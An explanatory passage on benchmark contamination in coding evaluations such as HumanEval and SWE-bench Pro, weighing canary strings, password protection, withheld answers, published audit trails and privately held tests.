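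A canary string doesn't stop a developer who ignores it, and it makes the benchmark easier to find for anyone who wants to train on it. It can also serve as a test, because a model that completes the string from memory has probably trained on a file that contained it. A model that fails to complete it may still have trained on the benchmark's problems, since most copies of them may lack the string. A blog post that prints a single HumanEval problem, for example, is unlikely to include it.

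Password-protecting a benchmark would probably only slow its spread, since HumanEval's compressed file did not stop people from copying every prompt. The OpenAI article that recommends passwords also includes three SWE-bench gold patches in plain text.

Withholding the answers would have helped HumanEval more, because its solutions were mostly new. In the experiments by Yang, Lin and colleagues, scores rose only when models had seen questions paired with their answers. But the EvalPlus researchers could not have found the errors in HumanEval's answers without access to them.

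These precautions would do little to protect SWE-bench. Its makers can mark or lock their own file, but the fixes remain in Django's public repository, whose developers have no reason to add a canary string.

### Audit trails and private tests

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed that every published leaderboard should include an audit trail. The audit trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did about leakage, and how uncertain the scores are. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also report a separate score for that part.

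OpenAI's audits show why this would be useful. The company published its overall findings but, as Ganhotra points out, not its verdict on each task. By the engineers' count, 482 public SWE-bench Pro tasks have no known fault. The model that passed 587 tasks may have passed all 482 of these, or as few as 338 if it also passed every broken task, so its score on them could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. A list of the broken tasks would be enough to calculate the exact score.

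A second score still needs careful reading, because a smaller set has a larger margin of error and removing faulty tasks does not remove memorised ones. Anthropic's comparisons without flagged tasks address memorisation more directly, though imperfectly. An audit trail can also cause contamination if it includes the names that hidden tests require. Publishing only the task numbers and the type of fault would avoid most of this risk.

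Ganhotra wants the same disclosure for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's tasks and gave no scores for other companies' models. Keeping a test private protects well against contamination from its public release, but a company could still train on its own test or tune its models to it, and outsiders could not detect either.

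An independent organisation can hold the tests instead, as Scale AI does with its commercial set. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although testing a commercial model still means sending the tasks to the company that runs it. Outsiders also cannot look for errors in private tasks. OpenAI could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro because anyone can download it. The same makers produced the other 1,134 tasks by much the same process, so many probably have similar faults, but only Scale AI can check them.
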